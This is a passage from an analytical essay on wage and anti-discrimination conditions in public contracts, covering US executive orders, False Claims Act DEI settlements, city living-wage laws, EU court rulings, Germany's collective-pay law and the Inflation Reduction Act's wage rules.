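These checks make a real effect likely, but its national size is less certain. If a contractor hires a black machinist away from a firm with no contracts, the gap between the two firms widens even though no more black workers have jobs. Firms also reported their own figures, and Leonard noted that they had a reason to exaggerate minority employment. This would bias the results if contractors exaggerated more than other firms, or increasingly over time. About half of the establishments in Miller's main sample were in retail, and he excluded establishments that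 were already contractors when they first appeared in the data. The results are therefore weaker evidence about companies that depend permanently on government work, such as large defence manufacturers.

### Paperwork and preferences

Critics who wanted stronger enforcement called the programme a paperwork exercise. The US Commission on Civil Rights, GAO and congressional committees all found it ineffective and blamed the government's reluctance to punish contractors. A firm could write an impressive plan each year and miss every goal in it, and firms in a sample from the 1970s rarely met their goals.

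Leonard replied that those investigations had examined the process without measuring its results. His own figures showed larger gains at contractors, and still larger gains at contractors that had been reviewed. The sample of goals also partly supports him, because firms that set higher goals achieved bigger increases even when they fell short. The paperwork evidently had a modest effect, and the critics may well have been right that stricter enforcement would have achieved more.

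Other critics objected that numerical goals push employers towards choosing people by race or sex. Defenders could reply that the regulations forbade quotas and that firms seldom suffered for missing a goal. This is a good answer to the claim that the order imposed fixed quotas, but it is less convincing about hiring decisions inside firms, because a manager under pressure to improve the numbers may favour some candidates whatever the regulations say.

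The employment studies cannot show whether a rising black share came from less discrimination against black applicants or from preference for them. Miller argues that employers would not have continued to hire more black workers after the duty ended unless it was profitable. That counts against the idea that the order had forced them to hire less productive workers, but companies can also keep policies out of habit.

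### The reversal of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, President Trump revoked Johnson's order through Executive Order 14173. Contractors could keep following the old regulations for 90 days, according to J. J. Keller's *Executive Order 11246*. The new order used the same contracts to discourage diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, many of which had aims similar to those of the old plans.

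| | Executive Order 11246 | Executive Order 14173 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients covered | Contractors, subcontractors and builders on federally assisted projects | Contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients |
| Duty | Not to discriminate; for larger contractors, a written plan with goals | To certify that they run no DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law |
| Main enforcers | Compliance reviewers in the Department of Labor | The Justice Department and whistleblowers |
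| Severest sanction | Debarment | Triple damages and penalties under the False Claims Act |

Recipients must also agree that compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to the government's payment decisions (quoted in Mondaq's *US Launches Unit To Target DEI Policies At Colleges*). That wording is meant to make a False Claims Act case easier to win. It may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so. In May 2025 the Justice Department set up a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases and encouraged private whistleblowers to do the same.

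Formally, recipients only have to promise to obey existing law, but the administration has not clearly defined which programmes it considers illegal. A university may believe its mentoring scheme is lawful, but closing it is cheaper than risking triple damages, so the condition can discourage lawful programmes too.

A federal judge in Baltimore blocked three provisions of this order and a related one soon after Trump issued them, but the Fourth Circuit suspended that ruling, according to Mondaq's *Executive Orders Targeting Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Stand*. On 6 February 2026 the Fourth Circuit set the ruling aside. The challengers had argued that the provisions were unconstitutional as written, and the judges called striking down a rule on that basis "strong medicine", as quoted in *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), which the government filed three days later in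 a similar appeal before the Ninth Circuit. Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* stresses that the decision did not address whether any particular diversity programme was legal. Recipients can still challenge specific actions against them.

Agencies had meanwhile put the certification into their grant and contract terms. A further order, Executive Order 14398 of March 2026, requires contractors and subcontractors to agree not to take part in "racially discriminatory" activities, according to HR Law Watch's *False Claims Act*.

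### Old clauses and new settlements

IBM reached the first settlement in April 2026, agreeing to pay $17 million. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First False Claims Act Case Targeting DEI Programs*, the government alleged that the company had tied bonuses to demographic targets and restricted some training by race or sex, in conduct dating back to 2019. In August, Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million (Justice Department, *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations*, 2026). The allegations covered conduct from 2017 onwards and included monthly reports on progress towards workforce goals, which could affect the pay of about 150 senior staff.

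Lockheed Martin later agreed to pay $29.5 million over claims that staff had pressed managers to add employees to a bonus list, or remove them from it, because of their race. More than 1,000 employees will receive $7.5 million of this, according to Boston 25 News' *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*, which also mentions a settlement with Accenture. A former Lockheed vice president whose complaints led to the case will receive $4.4 million. In the Deloitte case, the campaign group that sued received $4.3 million. These sums are a far stronger incentive to come forward than the few thousand dollars available to the whistleblower in Circle C.

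IBM, Deloitte and Lockheed all denied wrongdoing, so the settlements do not establish that the practices were illegal, but they show that large contractors would rather pay than risk a trial. Roughly half of the IBM and Deloitte payments was restitution, so each company paid about twice the loss the government claimed.

Mondaq's *Deloitte DEI Settlement Highlights False Claims Act Risk* explains that the case relied largely on the older equal-opportunity clause, which had put Johnson's order into each federal contract, and hardly at all on the new certification. For most of the period in dispute, the government required large contractors to set goals for minorities and women. It now argued that Deloitte had broken the clause by considering race and sex in pursuit of such goals. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since the old rules also forbade preferences, but a company that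 had gone too far in pursuing its goals under one administration became liable under the next.

The IBM settlement came less than 15 months after the revocation. The contracts already banned discrimination and the False Claims Act already provided the penalties, so the administration did not need Congress to amend the Civil Rights Act. By contrast, a president who wants to abolish the Davis-Bacon wage requirement permanently has to persuade Congress to repeal it.

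Miller's findings may not show that the hiring practices developed under Johnson's order will survive its revocation, because the firms he studied had stopped being contractors and nobody penalised them for continuing as before. Contractors now have a financial reason to drop any practice that the Justice Department might regard as a preference, and they may drop some of the better recruitment methods too.

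## City living-wage laws and European wage clauses, 1994 to 2026

In December 1994 Baltimore passed a law requiring firms with city service contracts to pay their workers at least $6.10 an hour from July 1995. The federal minimum wage was then $4.25. Church leaders had campaigned for the law after noticing that some people who used their soup kitchens had jobs. *Living Wage Ordinances* (2013), a guide from Local Progress, a network of local politicians, counted more than 140 cities with similar laws. In Europe, wage clauses often follow collective agreements, and governments have had to defend these clauses against the European Union's rules on trade in services.

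### One wage for every job

The city laws set a single minimum, often the hourly wage a full-time worker needs to keep a family out of poverty. If the poverty line for a family is $16,000 a year and a full-time job takes 2,000 hours, the living wage is $8 an hour. The city does not need to survey local pay, as the Department of Labor does under Davis-Bacon, and a contractor cannot save money by recording a skilled worker as a labourer. But the law does nothing for trades that already earn more than the minimum.

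A single wage rate also goes out of date, as old Davis-Bacon rates do. The City of San Diego's *Rules Implementing the LWO* (2025) avoid this by providing for a new rate every year.

Baltimore's law applied only to service contracts. San Diego's 2005 ordinance also covers financial assistance from the city and agreements over city facilities, according to the City of San Diego's *Living Wage Program*. Bernstein's *The Living Wage Movement* traces the campaigns to growing inequality, the privatisation of public services and tax breaks for business. Privatisation made cities partly responsible for low pay, because a city could save money by replacing its own cleaners with a contractor's cheaper ones. Local Progress regards the laws as second best to a higher general minimum wage, which many cities have no legal power to set.

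### Enforcement after the campaign

Campaigners were better at getting ordinances passed than at getting cities to carry them out. Luce's *What Happens after Laws Pass?* found that some cities enforced their laws well but that implementation was "weak or non-existent in many communities". Purchasing officials had weak incentives to enforce the laws, as elsewhere, and councils had passed many of them over the objections of the city executives who then had to implement them.

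Those executives could weaken a law without repealing it. They could grant waivers, decide that certain contracts fell outside it, or leave the monitoring to one employee with other duties. San Francisco's ordinance itself excluded people who worked less than a set number of hours. Because this threshold was part of the definition of a covered worker, firms could use it to pay less without applying for an exemption, and the city's labour office did not know how many did. The city later extended the law to anyone who works on a city service contract for any length of time.

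Luce found that the biggest difference between cities that enforced their laws and those that did not was how much outside groups were involved. In Los Angeles, which passed its ordinance over the mayor's veto in 1997, the coalition behind the law stayed involved after the vote and challenged exemptions. Boston gave unions and community groups seats on an advisory committee. A group with a formal role can see which contracts the city has exempted and ask why.

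Participation is a plausible cause of the better enforcement, and this explanation fits what Fine found about workers' organisations and labour inspections. But the comparison does not prove it, because a city with strong campaigners probably also has a council that cares more about the law.

Workers can also enforce some of these laws themselves. The ordinance of the City of Sebastopol (2024), a small town in California, forbids retaliation and lets employees sue as well as complain to the city. Workers on Davis-Bacon projects, by contrast, usually cannot sue.

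### Pay, jobs and the cost of contracts

Supporters' first evidence on cost came from Baltimore. A review by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports higher minimum wages, cites a 1996 study of city contracts by the Preamble Center for Public Policy. Contract costs rose by 0.2% in the law's first year, a fall of 2.4% after inflation. The city spent about 17 cents per resident a year on implementing and monitoring the law.

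One year is too short to show much. Some contractors had probably fixed their prices before the law took effect, and the study could not establish what they would have charged without it. In a city of about 700,000 people, 17 cents a head comes to roughly $120,000 a year, enough for only a few staff. That is a low price for compliance if contractors were paying the wage, but the cost figures alone cannot show whether they were.

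Los Angeles provides better evidence on pay. *Examining the Evidence* (Fairris, Runsten, Briones and colleagues, 2005) surveyed covered employers and their workers, and compared the employers with similar firms the law did not cover. It estimated that almost 8,000 workers received raises averaging about 20%, and that employers cut around 1% of the affected jobs. Annual staff turnover was 32% at covered firms and 49% at the comparison firms. Savings from lower turnover offset about a sixth of the cost of the higher wages, so the firms, their other workers or the city still bore most of it.

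*The Economic Impact of the Boston Living Wage Ordinance* (Brenner 2005) compared city contractors that had to raise wages with those that already paid enough. It found no sign that the firms that had to raise wages had cut jobs, and some sign that they had moved from part-time to full-time staff. But the survey was small, and it would have missed firms that had stopped bidding for city work because of the law.

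Opponents of living wages mainly predict job losses. Neumark and Adams (2003), in *Detecting Effects of Living Wage Laws*, compared pay and employment across American cities and found that the laws raised the wages of the lowest-paid but put some of them out of work. Critics replied that the laws covered far too few people to have such effects. If a law covers 1% of a city's low-paid workers and raises their pay by 20%, average pay among the low-paid rises by only 0.2%, which is unlikely to show up in a general household survey. Neumark and Adams found the clearest effects where laws also covered subsidised businesses, and those laws may reach more workers. But the surveys of covered firms are probably a better guide to the effects on contractors.

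### Complaints and inspections in Ontario

Ontario has had a fair-wage law for government contracts since 1936, with a schedule of minimum rates for construction, building security and cleaning. Two advocacy groups for low-paid workers, the Workers' Action Centre and Parkdale Community Legal Services, criticised it in *Ontario's Fair Wage Policy* (2017), a submission to the provincial government. They complained that the schedule left out newer kinds of outsourced work, such as catering and property management. It also covered wages but not benefits, so a firm that provided a pension was at a disadvantage in bidding. The groups proposed an office with authority to revise the rates every three years and raise them with inflation in between.

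According to the submission, there had been little or no enforcement. Officials could investigate only after a complaint, and workers had no clear way to make one. The province did not audit contractors or publish violations, so nobody could tell how common underpayment was.

The City of Toronto had a separate policy covering all its contracted goods and services. Its Fair Wage Office checked bids, visited sites, interviewed workers and reviewed certified payrolls. Between 2004 and 2016 it recovered about $4 million for almost 4,000 workers, or roughly $1,000 each. It found contractors under-reporting hours, paying in cash and calling employees "shareholders". The office had three staff in total to cover all city departments and agencies.

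Canada Fibers, which had a seven-year, $264 million contract to process Toronto's recycling, staffed its plant through five temporary-work agencies. One agency worker, Angel Reyes, had spent five years there on the minimum wage and lost his job after speaking to the media about conditions. The office found that more than 1,600 agency workers had received less than the required rate and ordered the company to pay about $1.33 million, including $200,000 in fines.

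The other $1.13 million was wages the workers were already owed, so the total was about 1.18 times the underpayment. That would deter a company only if it expected to be caught at least 85% of the time. The case came to light because of Toronto's broader coverage and power to inspect, but the city's penalties were hardly stronger than the American ones.

### Wage clauses in the single market

Under EU law, a company in one member state may offer its services in the others. A Polish builder can win work in Germany and send its own employees, known as posted workers, to do it. An EU directive of 1996 limits the employment terms that the host country can impose on such firms. The host can require its statutory minimum pay and the pay set by a collective agreement that binds every firm in the sector.

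Wage clauses fit badly with this system. Their supporters want to take labour costs out of the competition, but lower labour costs are often the main advantage a Polish firm has when it bids in Germany. Between 2008 and 2015 the EU's Court of Justice decided three German cases about how far a public buyer could go in requiring contractors to pay a minimum wage.

In *Rüffert*, Lower Saxony awarded a contract worth about €8.5 million for structural work on a prison near Göttingen. The contractor had to pay the wages in the local building agreement and make its subcontractors do the same. A Polish subcontractor was accused of paying 53 workers less than half the required minimum. The state ended the contract and claimed a penalty of 1% of its value, about €85,000. Germany's Constitutional Court had upheld a similar Berlin law in 2006, but EU law takes precedence over national law, and in 2008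 the Court of Justice ruled against Lower Saxony. Krause, a law professor, has since cited the 2006 ruling to the German parliament as support for federal legislation.

The building agreement did not bind every firm in the sector, so private clients could hire builders who paid less. The wage rule applied only to public contracts, yet a bricklayer on a private site needs protection as much as one building a prison. The Court therefore saw no evidence that the rule was necessary to protect workers. Supporters of wage clauses can answer that the state should be a model employer, but the Court did not treat the state as an ordinary customer choosing what to buy.

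*Bundesdruckerei*, decided in 2014, arose from a contract worth about €300,000 to digitise planning documents for the city of Dortmund. State law required bidders and their subcontractors to pay at least €8.62 an hour. Bundesdruckerei, a German company owned by the federal government, planned to use a Polish subcontractor whose employees would do all the work in Poland. The European Court of Justice held that Dortmund could not require the German wage for these employees. The directive on posted workers did not apply because no workers would move to Germany, and the required wage bore no relation to the cost of living in Poland.

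The following year, in *RegioPost*, the Court accepted a wage condition imposed by the city of Landau. The city had excluded a local postal firm that refused to promise the €8.70 an hour required by the law of Rhineland-Palatinate. Legislation set this wage directly for public contracts in every sector, whereas the rate in *Rüffert* came from an agreement for one industry. The work was also local, unlike the digitising in Poland. The rule still did not cover workers on private contracts, which had counted heavily against Lower Saxony, but the Court now gave more weight to a provision of EU procurement law that lets public buyers attach social conditions.

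Germany had no general minimum wage when Landau invited bids, so the wage set by the state was effectively the minimum for this work. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015. A government that now requires a higher wage on public contracts has a harder case, because it must explain why the national minimum is not enough.

### Fair competition and protection for local firms

Like Buxton in 1891, the German government justified its new federal law on collectively agreed pay as a remedy for underbidding. According to dpa-AFX's *Gesetz für mehr Tarifverträge in Deutschland nimmt letzte Hürde* (2026), the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, called the law timely because a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects would lead to many new tenders. The allegations in *Rüffert* are an extreme example of underbidding.

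The employers' confederation BDA argues that such clauses can be protectionist and conflict with the freedom to provide services, and that *RegioPost* does not give governments unlimited freedom to impose them. *Bundesdruckerei* is better evidence of protectionism than *Rüffert*. Dortmund's rule would have made the Polish subcontractor more expensive without raising the pay of any worker in Germany, and the subcontractor's employees might have lost the work. BGA, which represents wholesalers, exporters and service firms, predicts that the new federal law will reduce the number and variety of bidders and harm small and medium-sized companies most.

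Both sides describe the same effect, since a clause that stops one firm undercutting another also protects the firm with higher costs. The question is whether the losing firm was cheaper because it was more efficient or because it paid less. Counting bidders cannot settle this, because researchers would also need to know whether the firms that dropped out used fewer hours of labour for the same job or paid less per hour. Most German states already have wage clauses of some kind, so researchers could reasonably test this by comparing tenders just above and just below the contract value at which a clause applies.

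Some features of the German law favour established firms. A union or employers' association applies for its own collective agreement to become the standard, so some companies bidding for contracts will have helped to write the rule. Firms bound by an agreement can also obtain a certificate of compliance on that basis, while others have to prove that they meet the required terms. The certificate saves paperwork, but a small foreign company is likely to find the proof harder to provide than a large German one would.

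### The rules in late 2026

| | Main rule | Who enforces it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | States must ensure that contractors obey the labour law and collective agreements that apply to them | Public buyers and national authorities | The 2014 directive still applies; the Commission planned to propose a replacement in 2026 |
| Germany | Contractors must give workers on federal contracts the terms set for their sector | A new inspection office and the public buyer | In force since 1 May, but without the regulations that set the terms |
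| Britain | Outsourced workers should receive terms no less favourable than those of former public employees | Mainly the public buyer | Act passed in December 2025; the detail depends on regulations and a code |

The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers attach social conditions that relate to the contract. They must reject an unusually low bid if it is low because the firm breaks labour law. This duty does not help when a firm obeys the law but is not bound by the local collective agreement, as is common in Germany, where agreements cover only about 49% of workers.

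Germany's *Tariftreuegesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) is meant to fill that gap for federal contracts. It applies to construction and service contracts worth at least €50,000. It does not cover supply contracts, such as those for vehicles, office materials and computer hardware (Deutschlandfunk, *Bundestag beschließt Tariftreuegesetz*, 2026). It also exempts purchases for the armed forces if the tender begins before 2033.

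The labour ministry is to issue regulations that make the pay rates in collective agreements binding. On contracts lasting more than two months, the regulations will also cover holidays and working hours. These terms apply only to work done in Germany, which avoids the problem in *Bundesdruckerei*. It is less certain that they avoid the problem in *Rüffert*. A government regulation will set the wage, as legislation did in *RegioPost*, but the amount will come from an agreement for one sector and will apply only to public contracts.

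Workers can claim the required pay directly from their employer. If a subcontractor fails to pay its workers, the main contractor owes them their net wages as a guarantor. The main contractor can avoid this liability by presenting a certificate for the subcontractor, unless the subcontractor is insolvent. A certificate based on a collective agreement shows that the agreement binds the firm, but it is much weaker evidence that the firm paid the workers on this job what it owed them.

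The inspection office belongs to one of Germany's public pension insurers. It can investigate only when it has sufficient evidence of a breach, such as a tip from a worker, so it cannot choose contracts at random, as the American equal-employment office could with workplaces. From 2028 it will be able to request pay data electronically from employers, but the data will cover monthly earnings and not hours, so they may not show whether a firm makes people work unrecorded extra hours.

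The contract should provide for a penalty of up to 1% of its value for a breach, or up to 10% for several. The office must first find that a manager caused a substantial violation intentionally or through negligence. The table applies these limits to a contractor that underpays its workers by €250,000 in total and must also pay the back wages.

| Contract value and breach | Maximum penalty plus back wages | Chance of detection needed to deter |
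|---|---|---|
| €1 million, one breach | €260,000 | 96% |
| €10 million, one breach | €350,000 | 71% |
| €10 million, several breaches | €1.25 million | 20% |

The penalty depends on the size of the contract and the number of breaches, not on how much the workers lost. The buyer can also reserve the right to end the contract, and public bodies should normally exclude an offender from bidding for up to three years. These sanctions could deter a firm that relies on public work, provided somebody reports its breaches.

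The law has no practical effect until the ministry issues regulations for each sector. Mondaq's *National Action Plan To Promote Collective Bargaining* reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had not yet issued any. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, planned three extra ministry posts for the new procedure. The inspection office opened an information website on 1 September, according to Deutsche Rentenversicherung Knappschaft-Bahn-See's *Prüfstelle Bundestariftreue geht mit Website an den Start* (2026).

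Britain's current approach is narrower than the resolution it repealed in 1983. When a hospital outsources its cleaning, the law already protects the terms of the cleaners who move to the contractor, but the contractor can hire new ones for less. If the transferred cleaners earn £14 an hour and the new ones £13, the contractor saves £1 an hour for each cleaner it replaces. The previous Labour government used codes of practice to prevent such two-tier workforces, and the next government began withdrawing them in 2010.

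The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers put similar protection into outsourcing contracts by regulation. The Act compares a contractor's workers with the former public employees, so unlike the 1946 resolution it does not require the contractor to match the general rate in the district. It also does little for workers in services that the public sector never provided itself. The government's timetable of July 2025 scheduled the new code for October 2026. The body that outsourced the work, often to save money, will be mainly responsible for enforcement.

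## American wage conditions by executive order and tax credit, 2014 to 2026

In July 2014 President Obama signed Executive Order 13673, Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces, which would have made companies bidding for larger federal contracts disclose their recent violations of labour law. Federal rules already required contracting officers, who award the contracts, to choose a "responsible" bidder with a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. But the officers had no easy way to find out whether a bidder had underpaid its staff, particularly on private work. Later measures included a minimum wage for contractors, tax credits for clean energy and grants for chip factories.

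### Disclosure before award

The order applied to contracts above $500,000. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014), bidders would report violations from the previous three years of 14 federal laws and their state equivalents, covering areas such as wages, safety, union rights and discrimination. A firm with a clean record would only have to tick a box. If a firm reported violations, a new adviser in each agency would help the contracting officer decide whether they were serious enough to count against the bid. A firm could improve its chances by paying wages it owed or settling a dispute before the award.

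The order would have raised the cost of breaking the law anywhere in the company, including on work for private customers. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 by underpaying its staff and later bids for a contract worth $1 million in profit. If disclosure cuts its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, being caught costs it an expected $200,000 on top of the back wages. The total sanction is three times the underpayment, so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter the firm.

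Contractors would also have to give workers a statement of their hours, overtime and deductions with each payment. On contracts of $1 million or more, they could no longer make employees agree in advance to take discrimination or sexual-assault claims to private arbitration.

### The evidence behind the order

GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2010) covered the 50 largest back-wage assessments and the 50 largest safety penalties from fiscal years 2005 to 2009. Companies with federal contracts in 2009 accounted for 25 of the wage assessments and eight of the safety penalties. The White House cited the same report for higher shares, almost two-thirds of the wage assessments and almost 40% of the safety penalties. GAO did not examine whether agencies considered the violations when they awarded the contracts.

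*Acting Responsibly?* (2013), a staff report for the Senate's labour committee (HELP), repeated the exercise for 2007 to 2012. It found that large contractors accounted for 58 of the 200 biggest penalties and back-pay awards. Together, the 49 companies involved had 1,776 violations, and in 2012 they received $81 billion in federal contracts.

These figures show that a bad record did not keep a company out of federal work, but they are weak evidence that contractors behave worse than other employers. The committee's staff estimated that contractors employed about 22% of American workers, so their 29% share of the largest penalties is not much higher than their share of the workforce. Large companies also tend to incur the largest penalties, and they are more likely to have federal contracts.

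The White House also argued that firms with labour violations did worse work for the government. It relied on a study for an advocacy group. *At Our Expense* (Walter and Madland, 2013) found that, of 28 contractors with the worst violations, seven later had serious performance problems. The seven included Lockheed Martin, whose F-35 fighter was years late, and BP, which caused the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

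The study had no comparison group, because the government did not publish performance data for contractors in general. If a quarter of all large contractors have similar problems, labour violations do not help predict them. Lockheed also received $170.7 billion in contracts over five years, so it had many chances to fail on at least one. A 2003 survey that Walter and Madland cite is more persuasive because it compared violators with other firms, though it covered only one industry in one city. It found that New York City construction contractors with workplace violations were more than five times as likely to receive a low performance rating as those without.

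### The injunction and the repeal

The disclosure rules were due to take effect on 25 October 2016, starting with contracts of at least $50 million. The day before, Judge Marcia Crone in Texas blocked them nationwide, along with the limits on arbitration. She left the rules on pay statements in place, according to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Blocks Enforcement of Key Portions of Fair Pay*.

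The main difficulty was the definition of a violation. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016) explains, firms would have had to report findings by agency officials that no judge had reviewed. The agency that enforces union rights, for example, issued more than 1,200 complaints a year, and in 2015 about 12% of those that reached a decision failed at the first stages. Firms would have had to publicise a complaint before they could contest it at a hearing. Crone concluded that this probably denied them due process and, by making them "publicly condemn" themselves, probably violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

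She also found that Congress had already decided how to punish breaches of these laws. Davis-Bacon allows debarment after a hearing, but the general minimum wage law does not provide for it. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from firms that repeatedly broke federal union law. The Court treated the ban as regulation because it punished firms for conduct unrelated to their work for the state.

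The government could have met many of these objections by asking only about final judgments, but those take a long time. Under that rule, the companies in the General Services Administration asbestos dispute could have kept bidding for at least six years without disclosing the dispute.

Even without the injunction, agencies might have struggled to apply the order. The government conceded that contracting officers generally lacked the expertise to judge labour violations, and Congress had refused to fund the office that was supposed to train their advisers. Officials estimated the cost to contractors at $458 million in the first year and could not quantify the benefits.

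Congress then cancelled the rules under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn a recent regulation by simple majority. The House voted 236 to 187 for repeal and the Senate 49 to 48 (LegiScan, *US HJR37*, 2017). On the day of the Senate vote, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2017) reported that more than 300,000 people had been underpaid while working on federal contracts over the previous decade. President Trump signed the repeal on 27 March 2017 and revoked Obama's order the same day.

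After a repeal of this kind, agencies cannot issue a substantially similar rule, as a supporter of the measure pointed out in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2017). A later president could sign the same order again, but agencies would need permission from Congress to put it into effect.

### A minimum wage for contractors

Obama had also used an executive order in 2014 to set a minimum wage of $10.10 an hour on federal contracts. In 2018 Trump exempted seasonal recreation businesses on federal land, such as river-rafting companies. Biden reversed the exemption in April 2021 with Executive Order 14026, which raised the minimum to $15 from January 2022 and provided for annual increases. The order covered construction, services, concessions and businesses that used federal land to serve the public. The rate reached $17.75 in 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit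 Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight Over Federal Contract Worker* (2025).

Businesses and states sued over whether a president could impose this minimum without Congress. Biden relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, whose stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Order* (2015) explains that courts had generally accepted presidents' conditions that had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. Biden argued in his order that better-paid workers are more productive and less likely to leave, an assumption similar to the one behind the American wartime labour clause.

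Three appeals courts reached different results:

| Court | Date | Ruling on the $15 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | April 2024 | Refused to block it, because the challengers were unlikely to win |
| Ninth Circuit | November 2024 | Held that it exceeded the president's power |
| Fifth Circuit | February 2025 | Upheld it |

In *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), the Ninth Circuit majority rejected the nexus test and held that the Act's statement of purpose does not by itself give the president any power. Two other appeals courts had already taken that view, according to Notice & Comment. In January 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from the Tenth Circuit's decision, without giving a reason (Perkins Coie).

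Both positions have awkward consequences. If a loose link to efficiency is enough, a president could regulate almost anything about a contractor's business, since healthy and contented employees usually work better. The link was already thin in the Tenth Circuit case, where the company that sued sold river trips to the public under a federal permit. It is hard to see how paying its guides more would save the government money. But requiring Congress to authorise each condition specifically would have left Johnson's equal-employment order of 1965 open to much the same challenge.

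Trump revoked Biden's order on 14 March 2025, a day after his Labor Department filed a brief defending it as a valid use of presidential authority, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Ends $15/Hour Contractor Minimum Wage Rate After Filing Brief*. Mondaq's *Uncertainty for Federal Contractors* had reported that the administration wanted to preserve the president's power to regulate contracting, which helps explain the brief. Trump had just used that power himself in Executive Order 14173.

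The revocation left Obama's lower minimum in place for older contracts. According to the Department of Labor, that minimum rose to $13.65 in May 2026 but applies mainly to contracts that were made, renewed or extended between January 2015 and 29 January 2022 and have not been renewed since. For later contracts, JD Supra's *DOL* reported that it was unclear whether any general minimum above the national $7.25 applied, although Davis-Bacon and the Service Contract Act still set rates for many jobs. A cleaner on a 2021 contract may therefore be guaranteed a higher wage than one doing the same work under a 2023 contract.

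### Notice, and conduct outside the funded work

The Constitution also limits the conditions Congress itself can impose. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract. A state can knowingly accept the terms only if it can tell what they are, so Congress must state its conditions unambiguously. The Court has since made the same comparison in cases about private recipients. A wage schedule easily meets this requirement, but a promise to act responsibly might not, particularly if an agency decides what the words require only after the award.

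*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned funding conditions that reach beyond the funded work. Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court ruled for the organisations, six to two. The government could bar them from using grants to advocate legal prostitution, because that condition defined what it was funding, but it could not make them profess a belief as their own as a condition of funding, because that would also govern what they said with private money.

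The decision protects speech, so it does not stop the government from setting conditions on a recipient's other conduct. For almost sixty years, Johnson's order covered workplaces that did no federal work. A rule that made a company pay certain wages at all its sites would also regulate conduct, though a president might lack the authority to impose it. Requirements to publish statements or endorse a policy are at greater risk under the decision.

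### The Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which attached wage conditions to tax credits for clean energy. A company that builds a solar farm can subtract 6% of its investment from its tax bill, or 30% if it ensures that everyone building the project receives prevailing wages and that apprentices do enough of the work. On a $100 million project, meeting the conditions raises the credit from $6 million to $30 million. Projects below one megawatt, and those that began construction before 29 January 2023, receive the full rate without meeting the conditions.

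The extra credit usually far exceeds the cost of earning it. If labour makes up $25 million of the $100 million and the required rates raise wages by 20%, the developer pays $5 million more in wages but still gains $19 million overall. Congress could therefore influence pay on private projects without being the customer, though a developer that paid less could still take the smaller credit.

The wage duty also applies to alterations and repairs for five years after the project starts operating. Apprentices must perform 15% of the labour hours on projects begun since 2024. A developer that falls short can avoid a penalty by showing a good-faith effort, for example that it asked a registered training programme for apprentices and received no reply within five working days.

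San Francisco once used a good-faith standard in a similar rule about hiring local residents for public works. Round (2024), in *To Truly Invest in the U.S. Workforce and our Nation's Infrastructure*, reports that the standard was too vague to achieve the city's goals and that the city replaced it with fixed percentages. The federal exception is more precise because it depends on a request and a deadline, but a developer that does not want apprentices has little reason to look for a programme that has any available.

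### What a breach costs

A developer that has underpaid workers can keep the full credit by paying them the difference with interest, plus a penalty of $5,000 per worker to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If the underpayment was intentional, it must pay the workers three times as much, and the penalty rises to $10,000 per worker. A developer that does not make these payments loses the extra credit. The table assumes that a contractor on the $100 million project underpaid 50 workers by $5,000 each, or $250,000 in all. It excludes interest.

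| Outcome | Cost to the developer | Multiple of the underpayment | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures an unintentional breach | $500,000 | 2 | 50% |
| Cures an intentional breach | $1.25 million | 5 | 20% |
| Does not cure, and loses the extra credit | $24 million | 96 | 1% |

Few developers would give up $24 million when they could cure the breach for far less, so the threat of losing it mainly ensures that they make the smaller payment. This is a better design than either side's position in Circle C, because the cost of curing a breach rises with the underpayment and the number of workers and includes a penalty large enough to matter. The penalty can be harsh for small mistakes, since underpaying someone by $50 could cost $5,050, but regulations issued in 2024 waive it for some small errors that the developer corrects promptly.

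The developer owes these sums even if a subcontractor kept the wages, so it has a strong reason to demand payroll records from its contractors and to make them agree in advance to reimburse it.

### Enforcement by the tax authority

The Department of Labor sets the wage rates, but the IRS decides whether a developer has earned the higher credit. Developers have to keep payroll records but, unlike Davis-Bacon contractors, do not have to file certified payrolls every week. Tax auditors can compare pay with the wage schedule but are less likely to discover misclassification. Round advises states and cities to assign enforcement to an agency that has experience of investigating labour standards, and the IRS has little experience of that work.

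Outsiders can do less to help enforce wage conditions on a tax credit than on an ordinary public contract. The False Claims Act excludes tax claims, so a union cannot bring a case like the one Local 98 won against Farfield. Someone who reports a large underpayment of tax to the IRS can receive between 15% and 30% of what it collects, but cannot sue on the government's behalf if the IRS does nothing. Tax returns are also confidential, so a fair contracting foundation may find an underpaid crew at a solar farm without knowing whether the owner claimed the higher credit.

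Private buyers may do some of the checking instead. The Act allows developers to sell their credits, and a buyer that claims more than the project was entitled to may have to repay the excess plus 20%. A company buying $30 million of credits therefore has good reason to examine the payrolls or demand insurance. Unlike a union, it cares only whether the credit is safe, so it may be satisfied with paperwork that would protect it in an audit.

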